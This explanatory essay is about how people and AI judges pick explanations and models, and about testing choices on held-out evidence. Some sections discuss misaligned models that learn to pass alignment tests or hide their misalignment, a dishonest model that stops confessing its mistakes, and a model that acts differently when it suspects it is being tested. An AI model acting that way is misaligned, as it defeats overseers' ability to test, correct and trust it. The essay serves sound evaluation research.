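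Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied the steps that some models write out before answering, which people often read as an explanation of the answer. They had two models solve 15 simple maths problems, then deleted one sentence of the steps at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version of the later sentence had a different meaning, the original had depended on the deleted sentence.

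Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions about these texts. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had mattered to the later sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and those who took longer did no better. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 10 times (40%). Guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so agreement between participants was weak evidence that they were correct.

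The deletion test is strict, though. In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model would have planned its next step instead of stating the distance. A reader might instead pick an earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model can do without it because the problem gives the distance too. Deletion therefore shows what the next sentence depended on when everything else was still there, and the final answer may have depended on something different. The low scores are partly due to this strictness, although the instructions explained the rule and each question showed how the replacement sentence began.

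### Wanting one explanation to be true

An overseer may also have a stake in the answer, like a manager who hopes the hospital's readmissions are unrelated to staffing. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, studied how such wishes affect people who have two competing explanations of the same evidence. The experiment involved 193 students and no AI. The explanations were two carts, each holding an Urn X and an Urn Y, with different mixtures of purple and orange balls.

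| | Purple balls in Urn X | Purple balls in Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% |

In this version of the task, a computer picked a cart and an urn at random, with equal chances, and drew a ball. The students saw only the ball's colour and had to estimate the probability that it came from an Urn X. If the computer used Cart A, a purple ball has a 74% chance of having come from an Urn X. If it used Cart B, the chance is only 29%, so an Urn Y is more likely. Cart B fits the evidence slightly better, because it produces purple balls 60% of the time, compared with 47.5% for Cart A. A student who weighs both carts properly will answer 49%, while one who considers only the better-fitting cart will answer 29%.

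In half of the rounds, the students earned about 13 cents more if the urn was X. They could also win a prize that depended on the accuracy of their estimates, so the bonus gave them no good reason to overstate the probability of X. Qiao's theory is that wishful people give extra weight to the outcome they want. As that weight grows, the estimate from someone who weighs both carts rises smoothly, reaching 62% when X counts 1.71 times as much as Y. At that point, the estimate from someone who picks one cart jumps from 41% to 83%, because Cart A now seems to fit better.

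More than 60% of the students answered as if they were weighing the carts, and about 17% as if they were picking one. The bonus raised the estimates of X by 0.5 percentage points in the first group and 8.4 in the second. A different statistical model classified about a third of the students as picking one cart, but the bonus still affected those students significantly more.

The students did choose between explanations here, but Qiao inferred their choices from the probabilities they reported. Changing carts would have moved a typical estimate by more than 40 points, so an average shift of 8.4 points suggests that most pickers usually did not change carts. The theory also predicts a stronger bias when the carts compete more closely, but the study found no significant sign of this. The study still gives the hospital's doctors a reason to keep two plausible lists in mind, with a rough weight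 on each, instead of settling on one early.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

The person who chooses an explanation is often not the person who receives it. A lender might tell a rejected applicant, "You would have been accepted if you had earned €10,000 more." This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the applicant's details that would have reversed the decision. There are usually many such changes, and the lender decides which one to mention.

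*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* formally defines cherry-picking. Let F be the set of models the lender considers, A the set of methods for generating explanations, and u a rule that scores each explanation. Running every method in A on every model in F gives a set of possible explanations for one applicant, which u ranks, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not ranked first. This kind of cherry-picking can happen with a single model, unlike X-hacking, which can involve searching through models.

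In one of the paper's examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan. These are two of the changes that would have got her accepted.

| Change | Features changed | Distance from her real details |
|---|---|---|
| Income €3,000 higher, gender male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €1,000 higher, permanent job, one year older | 3 | 1.025 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, it should report the change that includes gender. Reporting the change without gender to hide the model's use of gender is cherry-picking. But the lender could look at both changes and then claim that its rule was to minimise distance, which would favour the change without gender. The paper calls this *omittance*. An auditor sees only the rule the lender states, so what the auditor can detect depends on what else the lender discloses.

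| What the auditor has | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The code, model, methods, scoring rule and random seeds | Whether the reported explanation ranks first under the stated rule, but not whether the lender tried other rules or seeds and left them out |
| Some of these, for example the code without the seeds | Whether parts of the lender's account are consistent, but seldom whether it picked a favourable run |
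| Only the explanations | Almost nothing, unless they contradict something the auditor knows about the model |

The researchers tested this with an imaginary lender whose explanations avoided mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with full access caught the lender when it claimed to minimise distance. When it claimed to change as few features as possible, the auditor found no problems in the first ten cases but found them in 8 of the first 100. If 8% of cases expose the lender, an auditor who checks ten at random will miss them all 43% of the time, and one who checks 50 will miss them all about 2% of the time.

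Without the random seeds, ordinary variation between runs hid the cherry-picking. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that banned sensitive features and one that didn't. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by the usual standard. An auditor who has only the explanations can catch a lender that claims to use a linear model if a higher income helps men and hurts women, because no linear model based on income and gender could behave that way.

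The definition of cherry-picking includes some innocent cases, such as a lender that reports the second-best explanation because of a software error. It also misses some troubling ones, such as a lender that openly excludes gender from the start. Excluding gender may suit applicants, who want to know what they can change, but it hides what a regulator most needs to see, so applicants and regulators need different rules for choosing explanations. The paper recommends that industries such as banking agree on their rules and random seeds in advance, which would make it harder to pick a convenient rule afterwards.

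### AI models as judges

People can't read thousands of explanations, so developers often have AI models judge them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation accompanying the answer.

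| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 rhetorical techniques but worked no better than a plain justification. Even on easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations.

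Judges became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and on average their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, which would make the problem easy to miss. Generic text that didn't support the answer had no such effect, and an explanation taken from another question made judges much more likely to reject the answer.

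The judges rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between them. If an explanation raised every candidate's rating equally, the ranking would stay the same. Explanations pose a greater risk when a developer accepts every candidate rated above a fixed mark, or when only some candidates come with explanations. The judges accepted 70.3% of wrong answers that had a plain justification, close to the 76.7% of correct answers they accepted without an explanation.

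Cai and colleagues also tried changing the judges' instructions. When judges saw persuasive explanations, telling them to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. The conservative instruction added 22.7 percentage points for one model but subtracted 1.0 for another, so a developer would need to test it on the judge it plans to use.

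AI judges also score descriptions of what happens inside other models. A *feature* in this research is a pattern of activity within a language model, and its description might be "words about rivers". To test the description, a judge reads short excerpts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the description. In some excerpts the marked words activated the feature, and in the others they are decoys.

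*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the decoys on Neuronpedia, a public website for such descriptions, were easy to spot because they had an average of 3.6 marked words, compared with 1.9 in the real examples. The software marked only strongly active words in the real examples, but to decide how many words to mark in the decoys, it also counted weakly active ones.

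A rule that counted marks, and was given the number of marks in the decoys, scored 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judges scored 0.838. In a preregistered test on 500 other features, a rule without that information scored 0.902, and the judges scored 0.844. The second rule's result was inconclusive on a small set of features from another model.

The judges do not seem to have used this shortcut, and when Chen removed it and retested one of them, its score stayed about the same. Chen also did not find that published rankings were wrong. But a judge's score of 0.84 is poor evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description can score 0.90. Chen recommends reporting the two scores together and checking that the judge scores badly when given the wrong description. One judge passed this check on excerpts without the shortcuts. Its predictions of the feature's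 activity correlated with the truth at 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

The hospital could try the same check on its doctors by occasionally showing them a feature list from a different model. If they rate these lists as highly as the real ones, their ratings can't be used to tell whether a list came from the model it is meant to explain.

### Comparing rival explanations

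Suppose the doctors have the two SHAP lists from the earlier example. One credits only prior admissions, while the other also credits the number of medications, which the model doesn't use. Both calculations are correct, but the doctors want to know which features the model uses.

Doctors could use each list to predict the model's output for other patients. This measures how well people can predict the model from a list, however convincing the list looks. But patients with many admissions tend to take many medications, so the two lists will lead to similar predictions for most patients. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that, in the extreme case, a misleading explanation can predict every output correctly. The analysts should therefore include patients for whom the lists lead to different predictions, such as people with many medications and no admissions. They also need a group of doctors who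 predict without a list, because doctors can often guess a patient's risk from general knowledge. Even then, they would need about 150 predictions per list to tell 80% accuracy from 70% with reasonable confidence.

An intervention is quicker. The analysts change the number of medications, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the prediction doesn't change for any patient, the model doesn't use medications, and the first list answers the doctors' question.

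Interventions can mislead when a model has more than one route to the same output. Suppose a model flags anyone with at least three admissions or at least ten medications, and a patient has both. Lowering either number below its threshold leaves the flag in place, so neither seems to matter. The analysts would have to lower both together, and with many features they can't try every combination. Some changes also produce very implausible patients, and a model's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

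Showing the doctors both lists takes almost no effort and stops them from taking one for the only correct account. But that alone may leave them confused, like the five people in Krishna and colleagues' survey who had no way to resolve disagreements. Each list should come with a sentence on what it measures. Here, one shows what the model responds to, and the other also reflects what can be inferred about a patient's likely admissions from their medication count.

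The hospital could go further and have someone make the best case for each list, which would stop a list from winning only because its defender was more fluent. None of the experiments above tested this, and their results give little reason to expect the faithful list to win on argument alone. Danry and colleagues found deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones, and in Cai and colleagues' study, explanations helped wrong answers as well as right ones.

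Advocates would be more useful if each had to name a test that their own list would pass and the rival list would fail. The analysts could then run the tests before the doctors decide. If nobody can name such a test, the doctors have no good reason to choose between the lists and should keep both.

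## Testing the chosen candidate on evidence not used to choose it

A test that helps the doctors choose between two lists, or the committee choose among ten models, can't also measure how good the winner is. The winner came first partly because its score was too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

Suppose each of the ten hospital models would, in the long run, put 35% of returning patients on the nurses' call list. The analysts compare the models on 3,000 past patients, of whom about 450 returned, so each model's measured share has a standard error of 2.25 points. The models share most of that error because they are all tested on the same patients. If only a quarter of the error variance is separate for each model, the best of the ten will look about 1.7 points better than it is, on average. If the analysts then test the chosen model on 3,000 other patients, the expected exaggeration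 is zero because those patients weren't used to choose it.

The exaggeration grows when there are more candidates to choose from. IBM Research (2015) describes an analyst who uses a dataset to pick foods that seem to matter, then runs a regression on those foods with the same data. The regression gives a p-value of 0.00009, although there is no real relationship. That p-value would be correct if the analyst had picked the foods before seeing the data.

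### Choose on one part, measure on another

The usual remedy is to divide the records into three parts before anyone studies them. The analysts train their models on the first part, and the committee uses the second, the *validation* data, to choose among them. Nobody looks at the third part, the *holdout*, until the committee has settled on one model, its threshold, and what it will do after each possible result. The analysts then run the model on the holdout once and report the result, whatever it is.

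The parts must be separate. If a patient has four admissions, all four belong in the same part, or the model may score well by recognising the patient. The holdout must also be large enough to measure performance precisely. With 500 patients, about 75 of whom return, the measured share of returning patients that the model catches has a standard error of 5.5 points, so a model that catches 35% of them could easily score 27%.

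### How a holdout wears out

A holdout gives an unbiased estimate because the model doesn't depend on the holdout data. If the committee sees a disappointing result, changes the model and tests again on the same holdout, the second model depends on that data a little, and the tenth may depend on it a lot.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who used holdout data to select variables. They created 20,000 cases with 10,000 random variables each and labelled every case by a coin toss, so no variable had any real relationship to the label. They used half the cases for training and held out the other half. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training half, and kept those whose correlation in the holdout had the same direction and was at least one standard error from zero.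 She then classified each case by a vote of the selected variables.

No classifier can predict a coin toss more than half the time, but the analyst's 500-variable classifier scored over 63% on both halves of her data. About 500 of the 10,000 variables will meet her conditions by luck, and their correlations with the label in the holdout will average about 0.015. One such variable is useless on its own, but a vote of all 500 will match the label about 63% of the time in the data that helped select them, and half the time on fresh data.

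Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the *reusable holdout*, lets the analyst use the holdout data only through a program. In the version called Thresholdout, she submits a model and the program compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout data. If the two are close, the program returns only the training accuracy, which she already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added. It stops answering after a set number of these noisy answers. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single case in the holdout data has much influence on what she learns.

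Thresholdout reveals very little about the holdout unless a model has overfitted, so the analyst has little information about the holdout to fit her next model to. In the coin-toss experiment it prevented the overfitting, though its figures could be off by up to 4 points.

According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a dataset can support may grow exponentially with the number of cases if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance. If each question may depend on earlier answers, the number grows only linearly, or quadratically with the reusable holdout. But Dwork and colleagues' own limit for the reusable holdout allows exponentially many questions, provided that no more than quadratically many reveal overfitting.

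These limits describe growth rates. The actual sample sizes are discouraging for a hospital that wants 100 accuracy figures, all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. If it fixes the 100 models in advance, a standard bound requires about 1,700 held-out patients. Dwork and colleagues' theorem for Thresholdout requires about 5.5 million, even with the smallest budget. They say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. The hospital could still use Thresholdout as a sensible precaution, but without the theorem's guarantee.

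Their second method, SparseValidate, is easier to copy. The records office keeps the holdout and answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model reached 30%. Ten answers can form at most 1,024 sequences, and the next model can depend on the holdout only through the sequence of answers given. So if a bad model fixed in advance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing by luck, the chance that a bad model passes after ten answers is at most about 10%. This rule is crude but easy to apply, and it gives the hospital a reason to ask few questions and keep the answers short.

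### What a pass is worth

For tests that models simply pass or fail, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model which passed is good:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of good models that pass / share of bad models that pass).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. In MacDermott's example, one training idea in ten works and the test is right 90% of the time, so the ratio is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, or 50%. A developer who discards every failure would train between five and six models, on average, before one passed. In the harder case, where one idea in a hundred works, a ratio of 2 gives about 2%.

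The 90% accuracy is an assumption. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls tests for signs of misalignment "still nascent". AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance than to test what it can do.

### Filtering models and training them

The calculation works for filtering because discarding a model does not change the models that remain. MacDermott compares two people who want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, so the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Bob's test is worthless because people could prepare for it. Training a model against an alignment test is like putting up the poster, if passing the test is easier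 to learn than being aligned.

Filtering can become more like Bob's method in several ways. For example, a developer might rerun the test whenever a model fails. If a misaligned model has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Nearly all aligned models will pass too, so the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 15%.

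Repairing failures has a similar effect. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass at the first attempt, while 1 aligned and 81 misaligned ones fail. Suppose the developer adjusts these 82 and gets half of them past the test without changing their goals. On average, 59 models have now passed, of which 9.5 are aligned, or 16%. Using the test score to decide what to adjust had almost the same result as training the models on it.

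Retrying many times also makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment when the ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is fairly easy, so that 20% of ideas work, or so hard that none do. If the first model tested passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. A model that passes after ten others have failed has only a 19% chance, because the failures make the hard case more likely. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes ends up with an aligned model 35% of the time, compared with 50% if the ideas were independent.

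MacDermott thinks that letting earlier scores guide the next attempt is still closer to trying things at random than to training. In this view, developers overfit to validation data, but far less than to training data. This is plausible when each attempt takes months of computing, but less so when software can try a thousand variations overnight.

### When the test belongs in training

A published reply to MacDermott applies the same rule to both strategies. Training on a test may make it easier for misaligned models to pass, which lowers the likelihood ratio. It may also make more of the models aligned, which raises the prior odds. The comparison depends on the product of the odds and the ratio, as these invented figures illustrate.

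| Use of the test | Models aligned before the final test | Likelihood ratio | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for the end | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| In training, where it mostly teaches good aims | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| In training, where it mostly teaches how to pass | 20% | 1 | 20% |

According to the reply, training on a test is most promising when the test would be hard for models to fake early in training but easy later. The developer can then use it to steer the model before its values settle, and loses little by doing so because the test would have been weak by the end of training anyway. Training on a test also makes sense if the developer can build in the desired property instead of waiting for it to appear.

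The best strategy also depends on how many training runs the developer can afford. A developer who can afford only one may have to use the model whether or not it passes, so improving the chance of training a good model matters more than improving the final test. With several runs, the developer should use the early ones to learn which ideas are bad. According to the reply, this is better than discarding failures and drawing again from the same list.

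Some tests do harm when used in training. The reply's example is rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes. This reward would be hard to earn for a mostly honest model with small faults, but a dishonest one could earn it by no longer confessing.

The algebra is right, and it refutes the view that developers should never train on a measure of alignment. But the reply includes no measurements of either quantity for any real test, so it doesn't show how often training is the better choice. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, warn that repeated safety training after failed tests can overfit to those tests and may teach a model to hide its misalignment. A developer who trains on one test therefore also needs a different kind of test that isn't used in training.

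### When the held-out cases are too familiar

Data not used in training can still be a poor guide to the cases that matter. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to predict whether training a language model on a particular dataset would give it a fault such as deceptiveness. Their predictor combines four numbers, including how often the fault appears in general and an AI's rating of how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. To combine them, they had to choose between logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, and a more flexible method, such as boosted trees or a small neural network.

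They fitted the candidates on results from 12 weaker language models and kept five stronger models for the final test. The scores below are AUCs.

| Evidence | Logistic regression | Flexible predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Validation: new datasets, but the same weaker models | 0.92 | Up to 0.95 |
| Leaving out one weaker model at a time | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Final test: new datasets and stronger models | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

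Chen and colleagues chose a predictor by the second row, for which they fitted each candidate on eleven models and tested it on the twelfth. Every trial therefore involved an unfamiliar model, as the final test would. They fixed this choice before using the test data. They didn't choose by the validation scores, which would have favored a flexible predictor, because the validation data contained only the weaker models and so couldn't show how well a predictor would work on a stronger one.

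The margins are small. Logistic regression led by at most 0.02 in the second row, and the standard error of an AUC on the 426 test cases was nearly 0.03. Across 200 other random divisions of models and datasets, the chosen predictor's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The study is therefore better evidence that validation data can rank candidates wrongly than that linear predictors generally outperform others on stronger models.

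Chen and colleagues also found a small leak. They had used six harmless datasets to decide how large a change counted as a fault, and one of those datasets was also in the final test. When they removed it and recalculated, 8 of the 426 correct answers changed and the AUC stayed almost the same. Checks like this take little effort, and a holdout that looks separate often has a connection of this kind to the earlier work.

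The hospital's old records resemble Chen and colleagues' validation data. If the records software changes next month, analysts can't use last year's patients to test how a model will handle the new medication counts, even if they carefully kept those patients' data out of the model selection.

### Judges who make different mistakes

Judgments from a new panel of doctors would also be evidence not used in the choice, but if the new doctors share the first panel's belief about medications, they will repeat its bias.

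Bayes' rule shows how much the overlap matters. In MacDermott's example, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass the first test. Suppose a second test also passes 90% of aligned models.

| Misaligned models that fooled the first test and also fool the second | Models that pass both and are aligned |
|---|---|
| 10%, as if the errors were unrelated | 90% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the second test adds nothing, even though each test looks 90% accurate when judged separately. Even weak tests can be useful if their errors are unrelated. Suppose 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely as a misaligned one to pass each test. If seven such tests have unrelated errors, a model that passes all of them has a 56% chance of being aligned.

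Chen and colleagues used their predictor's signals to remove suspicious examples from real training data. For all four models tested, training on the remaining data produced the smallest increase in misalignment, or tied for the smallest, on multiple-choice questions. But the predictor had learned from answers to the same kind of question. In an audit of one model in long conversations, concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 with their filter and 0.13 with no filter, a difference within the margin of error. The filter may help, but its benefit was much less clear in the audit than on the multiple-choice questions.

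For the hospital, these checks differ from the committee in useful ways.

| Second check | Why its errors should differ | Error it could still share |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who call patients at home | They see what happens after discharge | They may like the same sensible feature list if they see it |
| A critic whom the hospital pays for each fault found | The critic gains nothing by approving | Faults that nobody on the staff knows to look for |
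| Whether patients return | The result doesn't depend on how convincing a list looks | Planned returns, if the committee forgot to exclude them |
| Changing an input and running the model again | It tests the model directly | Inputs that stand in for each other |

The nurses and the critic should give their verdicts before they learn which model the committee chose. An AI judge from another company may be less independent than it looks, since Cai and colleagues found that explanations swayed most of the 14 AI judges they tested in the same direction.

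The hospital can measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap by planting faults. If each judge misses 20% of 50 planted faults and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss about 2 of them. If they both miss 8, the second judge adds little.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a choice. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, all the tests it recognises will share the same error, and running more of them will not help. Records of what the model did in real use would be more independent evidence, provided the model could not tell that anyone would examine them.

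### The hospital's final test

The hospital planned to run the chosen model once on the next 3,000 discharges and adopt it if at least 30% of returning patients were in the fifth of patients with the highest risk scores. With about 450 returns, at least 135 would have to come from that fifth. The model's chance of passing depends on how well it really predicts returns.

| True share of returning patients caught | Chance that the hospital adopts the model |
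|---|---|
| 35% | 99% |
| 33% | 92% |
| 30% | 52% |
| 27% | 8% |
| 25% | 1% |

The test separates a good model from a poor one, but it can't distinguish 33% from 35%. It is also a weak test of fairness. If 150 of the returning patients are under 65 and 300 are older, the measured gap between the groups has a standard error of nearly 5 points. A true gap of 15 points would appear smaller than the 10-point limit about one time in seven. If the committee wants the final test to settle fairness too, it should wait for about four times as many patients, which would halve the standard error.

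The 3,000 discharges should come after the software change, and the records office should hold the outcomes until the analysts have handed over every risk score. The nurses will still choose whom to call, and their calls may prevent some returns. If the model tends to pick the same patients as the nurses, this will slightly lower its measured result. For example, a model might catch 35% of the patients who would return without a call. If the nurses call half of the patients it would catch and 30% of all those who would return, and a call prevents one return in five, the measured share would be about 33.5%.

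If the result is below 30%, the committee rejects the chosen model and the hospital keeps its present practice. If the committee then wants to test the runner-up, it should wait for the next 3,000 discharges rather than reuse the same patients. A model that truly catches 27% has an 8% chance of passing, but if the committee tries up to three such models on the same patients, the chance that one passes could be as high as 24%.

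The analysts should test the feature list separately, because a model can predict well even if its list is wrong. They can shuffle the values of one input at a time among the new patients and record how much the predictions change. If shuffling an input outside the top five changes the predictions more than shuffling the top-ranked input, the committee should withdraw the list, even if the model passes its own test and the nurses start using it.

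## Reporting the alternatives that were not chosen

A final test can show that the hospital's model works, but it can't show whether the hospital would have reached the same conclusions using other reasonable methods. Suppose the hospital reports that Model 3 catches 4 percentage points more of the returning patients than Model 7. To judge that claim, readers need to know what other defensible comparisons of the two models would have found.

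### Running the other comparisons

*Multiverse analysis* means systematically varying the choices in an analysis and reporting how the conclusion changes. Each complete set of choices is a *specification*. A *specification curve* arranges the results from lowest to highest and shows which choices produced each one. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) presents multiverse analysis as a remedy for forking paths and extends it to AI answers to open-ended questions, which also depend on hidden choices about what to assume and value.

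If the hospital had three choices to make, with two options for each, it would have eight specifications. These results are invented.

| Model 3's lead, in points | Length of call list | Planned returns | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 200 | Excluded | Whole year |
| −0.8 | 200 | Excluded | Last six months |
| −0.2 | 200 | Counted | Whole year |
| 0.3 | 100 | Excluded | Whole year |
| 0.9 | 200 | Counted | Last six months |
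| 1.4 | 100 | Excluded | Last six months |
| 2.6 | 100 | Counted | Whole year |
| 4.0 | 100 | Counted | Last six months |

Model 3's 4-point lead is real, but it is the largest of the eight results. Its median lead is 0.6 points, and Model 7 leads in three specifications. The length of the call list matters most. Model 3 leads by an average of 2.1 points with the short list and trails by an average of 0.4 with the long one. If the nurses can call only 100 patients, the hospital has a good reason to prefer the four results for the short list, and it should give that reason in its report.

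### Seventy-one teams and one question

Researchers have also seen this spread by giving the same data to many teams. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players of colour. Their odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argue that the results differed because the teams interpreted the question differently, and that they vary only within a narrow range once the question is precise.

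A larger study gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers had asked each researcher beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared those answers with the estimates.

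Teams that favoured immigration produced estimates that were significantly positive 5.9% of the time and significantly negative 2.8% of the time. Teams that opposed it produced significantly positive estimates 3.7% of the time and significantly negative ones 11.9% of the time. Five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the two groups, after adjusting for factors such as the researchers' disciplines. One was whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of people born abroad) or a flow (net arrivals per year).

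Only nine teams opposed immigration, and other researchers dispute the finding. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) say in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that it depends on a coding error that in effect removed 80 estimates by four teams. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, each of these teams was the only one in its academic discipline category. Adjusting for discipline then absorbs everything distinctive about the team, including its ideology. Borjas and Breznau reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error.

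Both sides ran specification curves on the same data. Borjas and Breznau estimated the effect of ideology in 883 ways and found it significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. Their critics ran 84 models and could not distinguish the effect from zero in 81 of them. Each side chose which specifications to include, and each got the result it had argued for.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

The 71 teams reported their final models but not how they arrived at them. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) could see the whole process in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* because their analysts were AI agents, which write and run their own code and leave a record of every step.

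They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. For each question, they wrote short descriptions of two scientists with opposing beliefs and gave each agent one of them. Everything else was the same, including an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody told the agents to reach a particular result.

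In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten specifications, reviewed all its results so far and decided what to try next. At the end, it picked one of its 100 specifications to report. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports.

On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. That is 72% of the gap between human teams, which was 0.028. The human figure comes from 42 of the 71 teams, which Miao and colleagues sorted by whether the teams expected immigration to reduce support for welfare. Because the teams were sorted by expectation and not by political ideology, the dispute about ideology doesn't directly settle whether the human gap is real.

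The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any true link with attitudes to welfare. The agents still reached opposing conclusions. The gap was 0.008, or 40% of its size in the real data. An agent with 100 specifications to choose from can evidently find support for its belief even when the data are noise.

Agents with opposing beliefs also diverged on the other three questions, and on immigration when the agents ran on a different company's model. The gap on immigration persisted when the researchers specified which outcome and which measure of immigration every agent should use. This weakens the argument that analysts disagree mainly because the question is vague, though a precise question could still reduce the disagreement.

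The experiment's prompts encouraged the agents to rely on their beliefs. Each round began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question", and the agents' descriptions told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. Miao and colleagues cite two other studies in which suggesting a direction to AI analysts shifted their results only modestly. The 72% figure therefore shows what agents can do when repeatedly reminded of a belief, but it does not predict how biased they will be in ordinary use.

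### What the reviewers could see

An AI reviewer from a different company judged whether each report had a methodological error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. It passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%, and the results above come only from those. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 reports, with three reviewers per report, without knowing that AI agents had written them. A majority of the reviewers assigned to each report passed 31 of the 40, or 78%.

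The reviewers often disagreed about which reports were flawed. The AI's verdict matched the human majority on 70% of the 40 reports, about the same rate as if two reviewers had passed 86% and 78% of reports at random. The AI review is therefore weak evidence about any single report, but the AI and human reviewers both passed most of the reports on each side of every question.

Even a perfect reviewer of methods would have missed the bias, because it arose before the report existed. Miao and colleagues separate bias in *exploring* from bias in *selecting*. They compare the average results of agents with each belief and track the gap between the two groups. They measure bias in exploring by how much the gap grows from round 1 to round 10, and bias in selecting by how much more it grows between the round 10 average and the results the agents finally reported. If the gap were 0.001 in round 1,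 0.009 in round 10 and 0.020 in the final reports, exploring would account for 0.008 and selecting for 0.011.

In the real experiment, the agents began with nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between their results widened as they worked and widened again when they chose what to report, and both stages contributed substantially on every question.

The logs show how exploration went wrong. Two agents ran almost the same simple regression and found that support for welfare was lower where there were more immigrants. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated this as a finding. The other wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and decided to adjust for them. Both reactions are reasonable, but an agent that looks for problems only when it dislikes a result will end up with different specifications from an agent that likes the result.

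Agents with pro-immigration beliefs were also more likely to measure immigration as a flow, which tends to give positive results, and less likely to measure it as a stock, which tends to give negative ones. The final report presents a standard measure and a standard model, but omits the 99 other specifications and any the agent would have tried if its early results had been less favorable.

### How unusual is the reported result?

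Miao and colleagues propose a number to put beside a reported result. The *m-value* is the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data, drawn from a stated collection, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Let A be an analysis drawn from the collection, T(A) the result it gives and t the reported result. Then

m = 2 × min{ P[T(A) ≤ t], P[T(A) ≥ t] }.

The formula for the m-value doubles the smaller tail, as an ordinary two-sided test does. An m-value compares the result with those of other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis would give on hypothetical new data. A result can easily have both a tiny p-value and a small m-value, meaning that the chosen analysis gives a clear answer that few other analyses support.

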